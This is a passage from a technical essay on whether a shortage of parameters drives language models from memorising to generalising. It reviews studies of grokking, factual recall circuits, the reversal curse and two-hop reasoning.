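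The runs on both tasks provide a better test, because adding the capitals gives the model more to store without adding any arithmetic. The 5,260-parameter model was clearly short of capacity, as its recall of the capitals fell from 100% to 87.6% and it began to miss sums from its training set. Barron and White point out that if shortage produces rules, this model should have moved towards one, but it still got none of the withheld cases right. The smallest model lost its earlier success and scored below 40% on arithmetic overall. Shrinking the model and adding material to store both increase M/C, but here they had opposite effects on extrapolation. With models this small and so few withheld cases, neither effect is a safe guide to what happens in a language model.

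### Grokking: a rule learned with room to spare

The standard example of grokking, the late jump from memorising to generalising, is addition modulo 113. This works like addition on a clock face with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible problems. Experimenters train the network on some of them and test it on the rest.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) followed one training run of a small transformer in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. By step 200, the network had memorised the correct answer to every training problem, but its test loss had risen and its weights were at their largest. Over the next 1,300 steps, the weights shrank and a second, general circuit grew, but performance on the test problems did not visibly improve. Test loss began to fall at about step 3,500, and by step 6,000 the network generalised well.

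The general circuit does trigonometry. It represents each number as a position on a circle, so that adding two numbers amounts to adding two angles and a sum that passes 113 wraps around by itself. For an angle step ω, equal to a whole number of turns divided by 113, the network combines the positions of a and b using the identity

cos(ω(a+b)) = cos(ωa)cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)sin(ωb)

and the matching one for the sine. It then gives each possible answer c a score of cos(ω(a+b−c)), added up over several values of ω. The correct answer scores the maximum of 1 at every ω. A wrong answer can come close at one value, but it will nearly always fall well short at another.

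The network did not need this circuit to save space. The answers to all 12,769 problems take up about 87,000 bits. The network's stated dimensions imply roughly 227,000 parameters, which could hold about 180,000 bits even at Song and Ye's low rate, or 820,000 at the rate Morris and colleagues found.

Varma and colleagues explain the switch by weight decay. Training minimises

prediction loss + α × ½ × (sum of the squared weights),

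where α sets the strength of the weight decay. Even a network that gets every training answer right can lower its prediction loss by becoming more confident, which requires higher scores for the correct answers and usually larger weights. Weight decay pushes the other way. If two circuits both give correct answers, the total is lower when the network relies more on the circuit that produces the same scores with smaller weights. Varma and colleagues call such a circuit more efficient. The memorising circuit appears first because training finds it faster, and the general circuit later replaces it because it is more efficient.

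In a simple simulation, both differences mattered. When the general circuit was less efficient than the memorising one, the network never generalised. When training could strengthen both circuits at the same speed, the network generalised without a delay.

In this account, a memorising circuit needs larger weights for each additional example, whereas the general circuit already handles new examples. The account therefore predicts that memorising is more efficient with very few examples and the general circuit is more efficient with many. It also predicts a critical dataset size in between, at which the two are equally efficient.

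Varma and colleagues tested the first part by training some networks on random answers, which they could only memorise, and others on enough real data that the general circuit produced almost all of the output. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to reach a given score, while the general ones needed weights of the same size. Efficiency varied considerably with the random start, however.

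They also predicted an effect that nobody had reported, which they call ungrokking. They took a network that had learned the rule from the full dataset and continued training it on only a small part of the same data. When that part was below a certain size, the network's test accuracy fell from near perfect to near zero. This threshold was the same at every strength of weight decay, as the theory predicts, because the strength does not change which circuit is more efficient. They expected that some networks trained on an amount of data near the threshold might end up with a mixture of the two circuits. Of 200 runs, at least six clearly settled at an intermediate accuracy.

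Ungrokking helps to separate the effect of pressure to use an efficient circuit from the effect of having enough evidence to learn the rule, which the experiments on web text cannot do. The network had already learned the rule, so it had seen enough evidence to find it. It switched to memorising when there was so little to memorise that this became more efficient than using the rule. Efficiency therefore does influence which circuit a network uses, at least on tasks like this one.

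The penalty here is on the size of the weights, though, and the network had parameters to spare throughout. A different penalty might favour a different circuit, as the experiments on description length in small recurrent networks suggest. Grokking also occurs without weight decay, only more slowly, and Varma and colleagues suppose that something else in training also favours efficient circuits. They also acknowledge that the critical dataset size is a simplification. Networks that started from the rule reached about 70% accuracy with 800 to 1,000 examples, while one that started from random weights needed about 2,000.

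### Memorising slows down before space runs out

Capacity can still affect which circuit a network learns even when it doesn't run out. Song and Ye began with the guess that a network should memorise first, and so show grokking, as soon as it has enough capacity to hold the training set. They trained two-layer transformers of many widths on division modulo a prime, and measured capacity in the same kind of model using Morris and colleagues' random-data method.

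For the prime 113, half of the possible problems amount to about 43,000 bits, which would fill about 55,000 parameters at 0.785 bits each. The smallest models learned nothing useful. For several primes, including this one, the smallest models that succeeded were slightly too small to memorise the training set, so they had found a solution more compact than the list of answers. This fits the shortage claim, but somewhat larger models, which clearly had enough capacity to memorise the whole training set, also learned the rule without memorising first. Only even larger models memorised first and generalised later.

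Song and Ye explain this as a race. For each model, they measured how long it took to generalise on the real problems and how long it took to memorise random answers containing the same number of bits. Let f be the fraction of the model's capacity that the data would fill. The time to memorise was close to

12.07 × e^(11.1 × f)

passes through the data, for values of f from about 0.02 to 0.51. A dataset that fills a tenth of the capacity takes about 37 passes to memorise, and one that fills half takes about 3,100. Larger models memorise much faster, while their time to generalise falls less steeply. The size at which the two times were equal tracked the size at which consistent grokking began, although the match was systematically somewhat off. The fitted curves also implied that for primes above about 168 no model of any size would grok consistently, and none did at 197 or 199.

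These results mean that the simple version of the shortage claim, in which capacity has no effect as long as everything fits, needs revising. In these models, memorising was already slow when half the capacity was free, which gave the rule time to develop first. Slow memorising might also explain why Barron and White's smallest model got the withheld sums right even though it apparently had room to store the training sums. That explanation would not support the claim that models generalise because memorising is impossible. The evidence comes from small transformers on a single kind of task, and the time to generalise may include some time spent memorising, as Song and Ye note.

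### Wrong answers stored on top of a rule

The experiments so far treat memorising and generalising as competing. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, studied a network that has to do both. They trained a four-layer transformer on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, with 5% of the answers replaced by random wrong ones. No rule predicts those 2,000 answers, so the network can only memorise them.

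The network learned to add before it memorised the wrong answers in its training data. By step 4,000 it gave the correct answer to nearly all the additions whose training answers were wrong, although it had never seen those correct answers. After about step 5,000 it began to reproduce the wrong answers, and by the end it had memorised them while still adding almost perfectly on new problems. This is the reverse of the order in grokking. A shortage of space does not explain why the network learned the rule first, because the training answers amount to about 520,000 bits and a network of this size could hold at least 2 million by the lowest of the estimates above.

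Du and colleagues then examined how the trained network produced memorised answers. They converted its internal activity after each layer directly into a prediction for the first digit. On the additions with wrong training answers, the activity after one of the middle layers gave the correct digit about half the time and the memorised one about 10% of the time. After the final layer, the memorised digit appeared nearly every time, so the network was computing the right answer and then overwriting it.

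The mechanism is visible in individual neurons. For example, the training set gave the answer to 3536 + 4028 as 6108 instead of 7564. Before the network memorised the wrong answers, one neuron was active for sums in certain ranges, including this one. Afterwards, its activity on this problem was 0.18, down from 2.07, but had changed little on other sums. When Du and colleagues restored the earlier activity of neurons in the later layers, the network stopped giving most of the wrong answers, and its accuracy on new problems returned to 100%.

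A second task required combining two facts about invented people. Erasing information about the person who links the two facts from the network's activity also made it worse at recalling memorised wrong answers. A simple lookup from question to answer would not use that information. The components that produced general answers overlapped heavily with those that produced memorised ones, and seemed to be mostly a subset of them.

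This arrangement resembles the compact description of the Polish place names in the town example, which had a rule for most cases and a short list of exceptions. It also complicates the idea of a switch from memorising to rules, because memorised items can depend on general circuits. But Du and colleagues studied networks with few wrong answers, and they expect generalisation to break down as the share of wrong answers rises. They found the same progression from a correct to a memorised answer in a half-billion-parameter model, which they trained from scratch on the additions and not on ordinary text.

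### What compression means during pretraining

*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) describes training language models on ordinary text as lossy compression, which saves space by discarding detail, as a JPEG does. In a companion essay, *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, Conklin argues that the training text doesn't fit into the model's weights, so the model has to forget much of it, and that a lossy format "is forced to abstract".

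Conklin and colleagues ran 10,000 passages of web text through each model and recorded its internal activity. They estimated how much information this activity carried about the input, which they call complexity, and about the text to be predicted, which they call expressivity. A model compresses well in this sense if it discards details of the input that don't help with prediction. Such a model could still have an enormous number of memorised facts in its parameters, because the measure covers only its activity while reading.

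Conklin and colleagues followed OLMo2, a family of models whose developers published versions saved throughout training. In the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter models, the internal activity first gained information about the text to be predicted (expressivity), then gradually lost information about the input (complexity) for most of the remaining training. Across 47 finished models from several developers, the ratio of expressivity to complexity had a correlation of 0.52 with average scores on six benchmarks. The link may not be causal, since these models also differ in their training data and methods. Conklin and colleagues cite earlier research on simpler networks which found that generalisation doesn't always require this kind of compression.

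The OLMo2 model with 1 billion parameters, by contrast, went through the initial expansion but then failed to compress, and it drifted slowly away from the optimum for much of its training. This model has the least room for its training text, so it should have compressed the most if a lack of storage drove this kind of compression. Conklin and colleagues suggest instead that a model may need a certain number of parameters before it can compress well, which is much closer to Bricken's worry that small models lack the space for broad generalisations.

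## How does a model complete "X is located in"?

The argument from shortage is mostly about ordinary facts, not the random strings and modular addition that are convenient for measuring storage. Researchers have traced much of the process by which real language models answer factual questions. To complete "The Louvre is located in the city of", a model has to recognise the Louvre, register that the answer should be a city, and retrieve Paris.

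### From the name to the answer

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Mor Geva and colleagues, 2023) describes the process in three steps. In the early layers, feed-forward blocks add information to the numbers at the last token of the subject's name, until those numbers reflect many facts about the Louvre, such as that it is a museum and that it is in France. Information about the relation travels separately from the words "is located in the city of" to the end of the prompt. In later layers, attention heads at the end of the prompt extract the attribute that matches the relation.

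*Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) found that models produce the answer largely by addition. Several parts of the model each raise the scores of some candidate words, and no single part has to identify the answer. In a made-up example, "the Louvre" adds two points each to "museum" and "Paris", and "located in the city of" adds two points each to "London" and "Paris", so "Paris" has the highest score, with four.

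Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, looked for enrichment in newer models. For each relation, they fitted a simple linear map from the model's numbers for a subject to its output vector for the correct answer, then tested the map on subjects they had left out. They used three models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and only facts that the models recalled correctly. The map ranked the correct answer first 53 to 55% of the time, whereas always guessing the most common answer would have been right 14 to 18% of the time. The maps worked best about three-quarters of the way through the layers, so the models seem to build up facts about a subject gradually. This is a correlation and does not prove that the models retrieve facts the way the maps do.

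On this account the individual facts enter during enrichment, and the extraction step is the part that could be general.

### One matrix for a whole relation

Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked how simple the extraction step is. They approximated everything the model does between the enriched subject and the answer with one formula,

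o ≈ Ws + b,

where s is the list of numbers for the subject at an intermediate layer and o is the list from which the model produces its answer. The matrix W and the list b depend on the relation but not on the subject. If the same W and b work for the Louvre, the Prado and museums that played no part in estimating them, then a single operation serves them all.

The researchers estimate W by calculating how much each number in o would change if each number in s changed slightly, then averaging the results over several example subjects. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) points out that this method assumes only that o changes smoothly with s. The relation is linear if the resulting matrix also works on new subjects.

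For almost half of the relations, the formula matched the model's answer more than 60% of the time. It did much worse on some others, where the model apparently uses a more complicated method.

In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) studied whether 47 relations need 47 separate matrices. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, each matrix has more than 16 million entries, so all 47 have about 788 million. They trained a compact decoder that builds all the matrices from a small set of shared parts. The decoder has fewer than a million parameters, but it gave more correct answers than the 47 separate matrices estimated by the earlier method.

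That is at most about 21,000 parameters per relation, which happens to be about the size of the table of 10,000 towns in the earlier example. At these sizes, a model would save space by sharing one table and one such decoder if this replaced more than one duplicate table. But this figure is for the researchers' approximation, and GPT-J may use many more parameters for the same job. The decoder also relies on work that the model has already done. When Christ and colleagues replaced the numbers representing subjects and objects with random ones, small versions of the decoder could not even fit the training examples.

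Christ and colleagues then took a larger set of 79 relations and applied each relation's matrix to the subjects of every other relation. Many matrices were interchangeable. The matrices for the gender associated with an occupation, with a university degree and with a personal characteristic each got around 65% correct on one another's subjects. Several relations involving countries, including the one from a landmark to its country, formed a similar group. Some overlaps were more superficial. The matrix for a word's first letter also worked for superlatives, probably because "tallest" and "tall" often begin with the same token.

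Christ and colleagues conclude that the matrices extract broad properties, such as "country of X", rather than specific relations. A mechanism for "X is located in" may therefore be even more general than the argument from parameter shortage implies, but it would also be cruder. Picasso was born in Spain and lived for decades in France, so a mechanism that extracted only "the country of Picasso" could not answer questions about both his birthplace and his later home.

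The compact decoder could produce a working matrix for a new relation only if that relation was nearly equivalent to one in its training set. After training on arithmetic operations such as "plus 6" and "times 9", however, it was about 96% accurate on operations it had not seen. Arithmetic operations are related to one another in a regular way, whereas a method for finding a landmark's country doesn't help in finding a company's founder.

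### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Formulas like these summarise many layers of the network without showing the steps in between. Batson's team at Anthropic traced individual steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answered "Austin". It could have identified the state as Texas and then recalled its capital, or memorised a similar sentence.

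In the trace, features for Dallas activate a group of features for Texas, with some contribution from features for "state". Some of the Texas features respond to discussions of the state's politics, and others to phrases like "everything's bigger in Texas". Separately, the word "capital" activates a group that the team labelled "say a capital", which makes the model more likely to name a capital of some kind. The Texas and "say a capital" groups together raise the score of "Austin", both directly and through features that promote that word specifically.

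The team tested this by suppressing each group in the original model:

- Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals.
- Suppressing the features for "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left Texas largely unchanged.
- Suppressing "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

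They also traced the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, and this activated features for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". In the Stanford lecture, Batson adds that features for Georgia produced "Atlanta" and those for the Byzantine Empire produced "Constantinople". The team had to activate the new features more strongly when they did not represent a US state, so the circuit may work better for states than for other places.

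The swaps are good evidence of a general circuit, because the features for naming a capital produce the right answer for whichever place the team supplies. However, the link between California and Sacramento is still a stored fact.

The trace also contains a shortcut that connects Dallas directly to the features that promote "Austin". Someone at the lecture suggested that the model might just have learned that the two names often occur together. Batson replied that Dallas and Houston also occur together, yet the model doesn't answer "Houston", so it must be using the word "capital" as well. But Batson conceded that "capital" and "Dallas" may be enough alone. The model still says "Austin" when given the odd phrase "the capital of Dallas is".

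That answer could also have come through the Texas features, since the name Dallas may activate them in any sentence. But the direct connection means the model has a memorised association as well as the general route. If a shortage of parameters made models replace lookups with general circuits, we might expect training to have removed this redundant association, although a single association may take up too little space to matter.

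### A small table with many uses

To do a plain sum such as 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku follows two paths in parallel. One estimates that the total is near 92. The other uses the stored table entry for 6 and 9, which the model also uses in journal dates and astronomical tables, to find that the total ends in 5. Together they lead to 95.

In the journal example, the model predicts the year of volume 36 of *Polymer*. The Batson team's trace shows the same table entry combining with features for journals founded around 1960. When they replaced the entry for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does.

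A test like this is necessary because a feature can be active without affecting the answer. The Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish, describes two features that were both active on the word "green" in a prompt and responded to similar texts elsewhere. Suppressing one changed the model's answer from green to red, but suppressing the other did not.

The model can also use the result of an addition as an intermediate step. Given (4 + 5) × 3, written as a line of code, it correctly outputs 27. The features for 4 + 5 push it towards outputting "9", but they also activate features that use the 9 in the multiplication. Other features, which detect the type of expression, strengthen this second use.

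This is a clear case of general access to a stored item, but it is weak evidence that a shortage of parameters is the cause. The final digits of all hundred single-digit sums take up only about 330 bits, so a model with billions of parameters could in principle hold thousands of copies of them, one for each kind of text. A shortage of examples is a more plausible reason for sharing one copy, because tables of astronomical observation times are probably too rare in the training text to teach a model a separate set of sums. The traces don't show how the model recognises that a particular table or citation requires addition, which is an essential part of the access mechanism.

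### Facts with no rule behind them

Researchers have had much less success explaining how models look up the facts themselves. In a series of posts called *Fact Finding*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied how Pythia 2.8B, an open model, recalls which sport each of 1,500 athletes plays. The team isolated the part of the network that does this, five feed-forward layers with about 50,000 neurons. Given the tokens of an athlete's name, these layers reliably produced the sport, but the team could not fully explain how.

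They then argued that some lookups may have no such explanation. Their argument depends on distinguishing features that describe many examples from features that pick out only one, or a few closely related ones. The feature "has the first name George" applies to many athletes but is little help in finding their sport, while "is LeBron James" is useful for finding the sport but applies to only one person. In what they call pure memorisation, none of the broad features help, and earlier examples are no guide to new ones. For instance, knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers does not help you work out Donovan Mitchell's team.

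A network can still get every answer right. Suppose one neuron has an activity of 3 for LeBron James, 1 for Aaron Judge, and other values for everyone else. That neuron is a small lookup table, and the network adds up thousands of such tables so that the right sport gets the highest total. We could describe every neuron exactly, but that would only restate the tables, and there would be no intermediate step comparable to "Texas".

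The conclusion follows almost directly from the definition of pure memorisation, so its practical relevance depends on how closely real facts fit that definition. The team acknowledge that their athletes fit it imperfectly, because the last part of a name gives some information about the sport, perhaps by reflecting the athlete's background. They call this middle case "memorisation with rules of thumb" and compare it to English plurals, where adding "s" usually works but a speaker has to memorise exceptions such as "children". The rule about Polish place names in the town example was also a rule of thumb. Facts can also be correlated with one another, in which case a model can store them together using fewer parameters than it would need to store them separately.

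A shortage of parameters could make a model more likely to use these regularities. But in the athlete task the arbitrary part of each fact appears to be large, since the model does considerably better than the team would expect if it used only rules of thumb about names.

### Stored but hard to reach

If access to stored facts were fully general, a model could retrieve any of them however it was asked. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* on 13 models with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To check that a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the answer and either asked it to continue or ended the passage with a question. They then removed the passage and asked four questions, two in the original direction (where did Oasis first play?) and two in reverse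 (which band first played at the Boardwalk?). They counted a fact as known only if the model usually answered all four correctly.

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, had stored 95 to 98% of the facts by this test. But when they had to answer immediately, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts. When Calderon and colleagues let them reason first, that share fell to 11 or 12%.

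Calderon and colleagues compared questions that stayed close to the Wikipedia text with more natural versions, and found no significant effect of wording in any of 104 tests. This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that models can store a fact once and use it for many phrasings.

However, Gemini-3-Pro was considerably worse at recalling obscure facts, even when it had stored them. It had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited pages and could recall 63.3% of these. For the most visited pages, it had stored 99.5% and could recall 84.6% of these. A single mechanism that worked equally well for every stored fact should not produce such a gap. The model may partly learn to recall each fact separately. Obscure facts may also be stored more weakly, so that the model needs the extra clues in the original passage, which averaged over 100 words. The researchers chose facts that a model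 should not be able to guess from the passage, but a passage can help with recall without revealing the answer.

Across four sizes of Gemma3, a family of open models from Google, the share of facts that the models had not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. The share that they had stored but could not recall rose to a peak of 40% when they answered immediately. Storing more facts was therefore not enough to make them all accessible. The increase does not show that larger models are worse at recalling what they have stored, because part of it is inevitable when a model has more stored facts that it could fail to recall.

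### Facts that work in one direction

The reverse questions point to a more basic limit. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, gave existing models further training on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*". Some facts always began with the name and others always began with the description. There were 30 of each, and each fact appeared in 30 different wordings. The largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, gave these results on new questions:

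| Order during training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The model could complete a fact when it was reworded but not when its order was reversed. When Berglund and colleagues gave it a description that had always followed the name in training, the correct name was no more probable than a random one. They found the same in smaller versions of GPT-3 and in another family of models. Adding other facts in both orders to the training data did not help.

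A similar asymmetry appears with real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but it could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. These figures are less conclusive because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training text.

Models can easily reverse a fact written in the prompt, but not one stored in their parameters. The three-step account of recall may explain why. Training on "Oasis first played at the Boardwalk" teaches the model to add the Boardwalk to its numbers for Oasis, but does not teach it to add Oasis to its numbers for the Boardwalk.

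Calderon and colleagues argue that models store the link in both directions but fail to recall it in one. Their evidence is that reverse questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form. However, a link stored in only one direction could produce the same result. If Oasis is among the options, the model can retrieve the Boardwalk from Oasis and match it to the question, without having to recall Oasis from the Boardwalk alone.

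This limit depends heavily on how a model is trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that on one reversal test, GLM, which learns partly by filling in gaps in a text, was about 80% accurate, while Llama, which learns to predict the next token, was 0% accurate. Further training with a different method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact, which also greatly improved the models' answers to reverse questions.

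Golovneva and colleagues note that the problem persists even in models trained on trillions of tokens, because so many facts are rare. This is a difficulty for the shortage claim, because these models are trained on far more text than they can store, and one record that worked in both directions would take less space than two. If a shortage of parameters were enough to make training find shared solutions, this should be one of the more obvious ones to find. But next-token prediction does not reward a link from the Boardwalk to Oasis until the training text states the fact in that order.

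### Giving a model access to memorised facts

Access can also improve after a model has memorised something, as Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) found in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*. They invented 100 facts for each of five relations, such as who someone's mother is. They first trained existing models on pairs of names joined by a made-up, meaningless token, with a different token for each relation. The models could then complete a pair when given the first name and the token, but not from the first name alone.

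Next, Wu and colleagues briefly trained the models on some of the same pairs using an ordinary question, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" The models could then answer that question for the remaining pairs too. They also improved on versions of the question that they had not seen. In one test, a model with 1.5 billion parameters memorised 100 facts about authors and then learned an ordinary question with 50 of them. How well it handled new wordings depended on how thoroughly it had memorised the facts:

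| Passes through the facts while memorising | Correct answers to new wordings |
|---|---|
| 3 | 35% |
| 6 | 89% |
| 10 | 98% |
| 20 | 98% |

Training on one fact in one wording, repeated eight times, was enough to raise accuracy on new wordings to about 75%. This generalisation did not occur when the model had memorised only the pairs of names, without the made-up token. The token evidently gave all the facts of one relation a common point of access. Once the model had connected an ordinary question to that point, it could retrieve facts it had never seen with that question.

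This is some of the strongest evidence that a model can retrieve facts in a general way even when it stores each one individually. The pairs were arbitrary, so the model had to memorise each one, but a single example was enough to let it use most of them to answer a new question. The result also shows that memorising need not prevent later generalisation, since more thorough memorising made generalisation easier.

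However, the models had already learned from ordinary text what a question about someone's mother means, so the experiment shows that they can connect new facts to existing machinery, but not how that machinery developed. Access to the memorised facts was also limited. After training on reverse questions for some of the facts about mothers, the model correctly answered only 26% of the reverse questions about the others. Accuracy reached only 36% on questions that required combining two memorised facts. When the facts were in the prompt, the model correctly answered 100% of the reverse questions and 95% of those that combined two facts.

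### Does general access depend on a shortage of space?

Few of these studies can show whether a shortage of parameters produced the access mechanisms they found. The traces of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the relation matrices and the work on athletes all come from finished models. Wu and colleagues tested eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, but the few hundred facts they added were too few to fill any of them. The sets of facts in the reversal experiments were also too small. The Gemma3 models differ much more in capacity, but they were also trained on different amounts of text.

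Ravfogel and colleagues did vary capacity directly, in small, single-layer transformers. They invented 4,096 subjects and between 2 and 16 relations, and assigned the answers at random. Each subject has an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts along with the rest of the model. The researchers varied its length from 32 to 768.

The trained models stored the facts in the embeddings. Each embedding was approximately a sum of codes, one for each of the subject's answers, and the feed-forward block selected the code that matched the relation. To test whether the block was general, the researchers froze it, invented a new set of facts, and wrote these into the embeddings using the same codes. The block could find the right answer for many of the new facts without further training, so it had learned how to select answers independently of the particular facts it was trained on.

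Ravfogel and colleagues point out that storing facts in the embeddings takes about as many parameters overall as storing them in the other weights. With 16 relations, the facts amount to about 690,000 bits, and the shortest embeddings that held them all in these tests had 128 numbers per subject, or about 524,000 parameters in total. The advantage of using the embeddings is that the feed-forward block can stay small.

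The general block appeared in every configuration that had enough room for the facts, including those with far more than enough, so it also did not depend on a shortage of parameters. With two relations and the longest embeddings, for example, the model had about 3.1 million embedding parameters for about 86,000 bits of facts. Whether training could adjust the embeddings mattered more. When the researchers fixed them at random values, the model had to store the facts in its other weights and needed embeddings of at least 512 numbers to memorise all 16 relations.

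These experiments cannot show whether a shortage would make a model merge different ways of asking the same question, because each relation had only one wording. When the embeddings were too short for the facts, with 24 to 48 numbers for 16 relations, about 80% of the wrong answers were correct for the same subject but a different relation, as if a model had given someone's birthplace when asked for their employer. This would have happened less than 1% of the time by chance. The shortage of space made general access less accurate because the codes for different answers had begun to overlap and the block could no longer separate them reliably.

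## Can a model store a fact once and use it at either step?

A two-hop question, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", requires two facts in sequence. These questions are a strict test of whether a model stores facts economically. A model that stored each fact once, in a form it could use at either step, could answer every combination of facts without storing anything more. But a transformer that answers immediately runs through its layers once, in a fixed order. By the time it has found Texas, it has passed its early layers, so it can find the capital of Texas only if a later layer holds that fact.

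### Which layers hold which facts

Suppose an eight-layer model takes the first step in layers 1 to 4 and the second in layers 5 to 8. It has learned that Ann's mother is Beth, Beth's boss is Carl, and Carl's mother is Dora.

| Question | Layers 1 to 4 must hold | Layers 5 to 8 must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Who is Ann's mother's boss? | Ann's mother is Beth | Beth's boss is Carl |
| Who is Beth's boss's mother? | Beth's boss is Carl | Carl's mother is Dora |

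To answer both questions, the model needs the fact about Beth's boss in both halves.

Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, work out what this costs. With N people and R relations, picking out the right person takes log2(N) bits. Memorising every two-hop answer separately takes N × R² × log2(N) bits, because there are R² pairs of relations for each person. Storing each single fact takes N × R × log2(N) bits, and storing it twice takes double that. For 1,000 people, leaving aside the bits for their names, the totals are:

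| What the model stores | With 17 relations | With 4 relations |
|---|---|---|
| Every two-hop answer separately | 2.9 million bits | 159,000 bits |
| Every fact twice | 339,000 bits | 80,000 bits |
| Every fact once | 169,000 bits | 40,000 bits |

Even with duplicate copies of the facts, combining facts takes far fewer parameters than memorising answers when there are many relations. To store each fact only once, a model has to reuse the same layers for the second step. It can do this by writing "Ann's mother is Beth" and reading that sentence as new input, which researchers call chain of thought.

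### A circuit with two copies

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 random facts about 2,000 invented entities. They used 95% of the facts to build two-hop questions and trained the model on some of these. The other 5% were isolated facts, which the model saw only on their own.

The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but at that point it could answer at most 9.2% of new questions built from the ordinary facts. After roughly 50 times as much training it answered nearly all of them, which is another case of grokking. It still had not learned to answer questions that combined two isolated facts after 2 million steps.

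Wang and colleagues found the circuit by replacing the activity at one point in the network with activity from a slightly different question and checking whether the answer changed. In the trained model, the layers up to the fifth find the intermediate entity (Beth, in the example above), and the later layers use it to find the answer. The intermediate entity was present before the model generalised, but it had little effect on the answer. The later layers learned to use it during the long second phase of training.

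This explains the failure on isolated facts. The later layers store a copy of a fact only if training uses that fact at the second step. *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this by removing certain facts from the second step of every training question. Training still included these facts on their own and at the first step, but the model failed every new question that needed them at the second step.

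Wang and colleagues attribute the late switch to the general circuit's greater efficiency, as Varma and colleagues did for modular addition. In a typical run, memorising required storing 40,000 facts and 273,600 two-hop answers, while the general circuit stored at most 78,000 facts, counting duplicates. Stronger weight decay made the switch happen earlier.

The model had enough space to memorise everything, however. All 313,600 items come to about 3.4 million bits. The network's dimensions imply about 57 million parameters, which could hold some 44 million bits even at the lowest rate in the earlier measurements. Larger models behaved the same way and needed fewer training steps. Adding entities while keeping the ratio of two-hop questions to single facts fixed didn't change the pattern either. Raising that ratio sped up generalisation, and it also increases how much storage the general circuit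 saves relative to memorising. So the relative storage needs of the two solutions mattered here, although the model had room for both.

Wang and colleagues also trained models to compare two entities, for example by age. Comparison also needs two facts, but neither depends on the other, so the lower layers can look up both at once. The model stored each fact in one place and could compare entities using isolated facts. The duplicates in the two-hop task therefore come from having to use facts in order.

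### Using bits to count the copies

Johnston and colleagues looked for the duplicates without examining the network's internals. They trained transformers with 250,000 to 15 million parameters on questions about invented people, covering 17 relations and a few other properties such as birth city. For each storage scheme, they calculated how many bits a model must have stored to predict the answers as well as it did. The scheme the model actually uses should give a total close to the known limit of about 2 bits per parameter.

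Storing each fact twice best explained the results for models that answered immediately. The results were closer to what we would expect from a single copy of each fact when models wrote out the intermediate person before answering.

The measurement is rough because the models in this set of runs stored about 1.6 bits per parameter on single facts instead of 2, and the one-copy and two-copy schemes differ only by a factor of two. Tests on new questions independently support the two-copy account. Without chain of thought, the models could answer a new two-hop question if both of its facts had appeared at the right steps in other questions, and failed otherwise. Johnston and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read the intermediate person from the models' internal activity. The classifiers did no better on models that seemed to combine facts than on one that seemed to memorise, so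 they did not confirm the two-copy account.

### Small models that keep memorising

In another experiment, Johnston and colleagues reduced the number of relations from 17 to 4 and kept ten two-hop questions in training for every single-fact question. The small models learned the two-hop answers one by one. They did little better than guessing on single facts and could not answer any held-out questions. The number of bits they stored matched what would be expected if they had memorised each answer separately, even though combining facts would have let them answer more questions with the same number of parameters.

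The shortage claim predicts the opposite, because these models had run out of room for separate answers and a cheaper method was available.

Johnston and colleagues suggest that the order of learning is responsible. With four relations, each two-hop question appears 2.5 times as often as each single-fact question, so memorising two-hop answers reduces the training loss faster. The model memorises them until it has no capacity left. To combine facts, it would first have to learn the single facts, but it can only make room for them by losing answers it has already memorised. That would make its predictions worse in the short term, and because training moves by small improvements, the model keeps the memorised answers.

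On this account, the shortage of parameters keeps the model from finding the general solution. The networks that grokked modular addition had enough capacity to keep their memorised answers while a second circuit formed, but a network whose capacity is already full does not.

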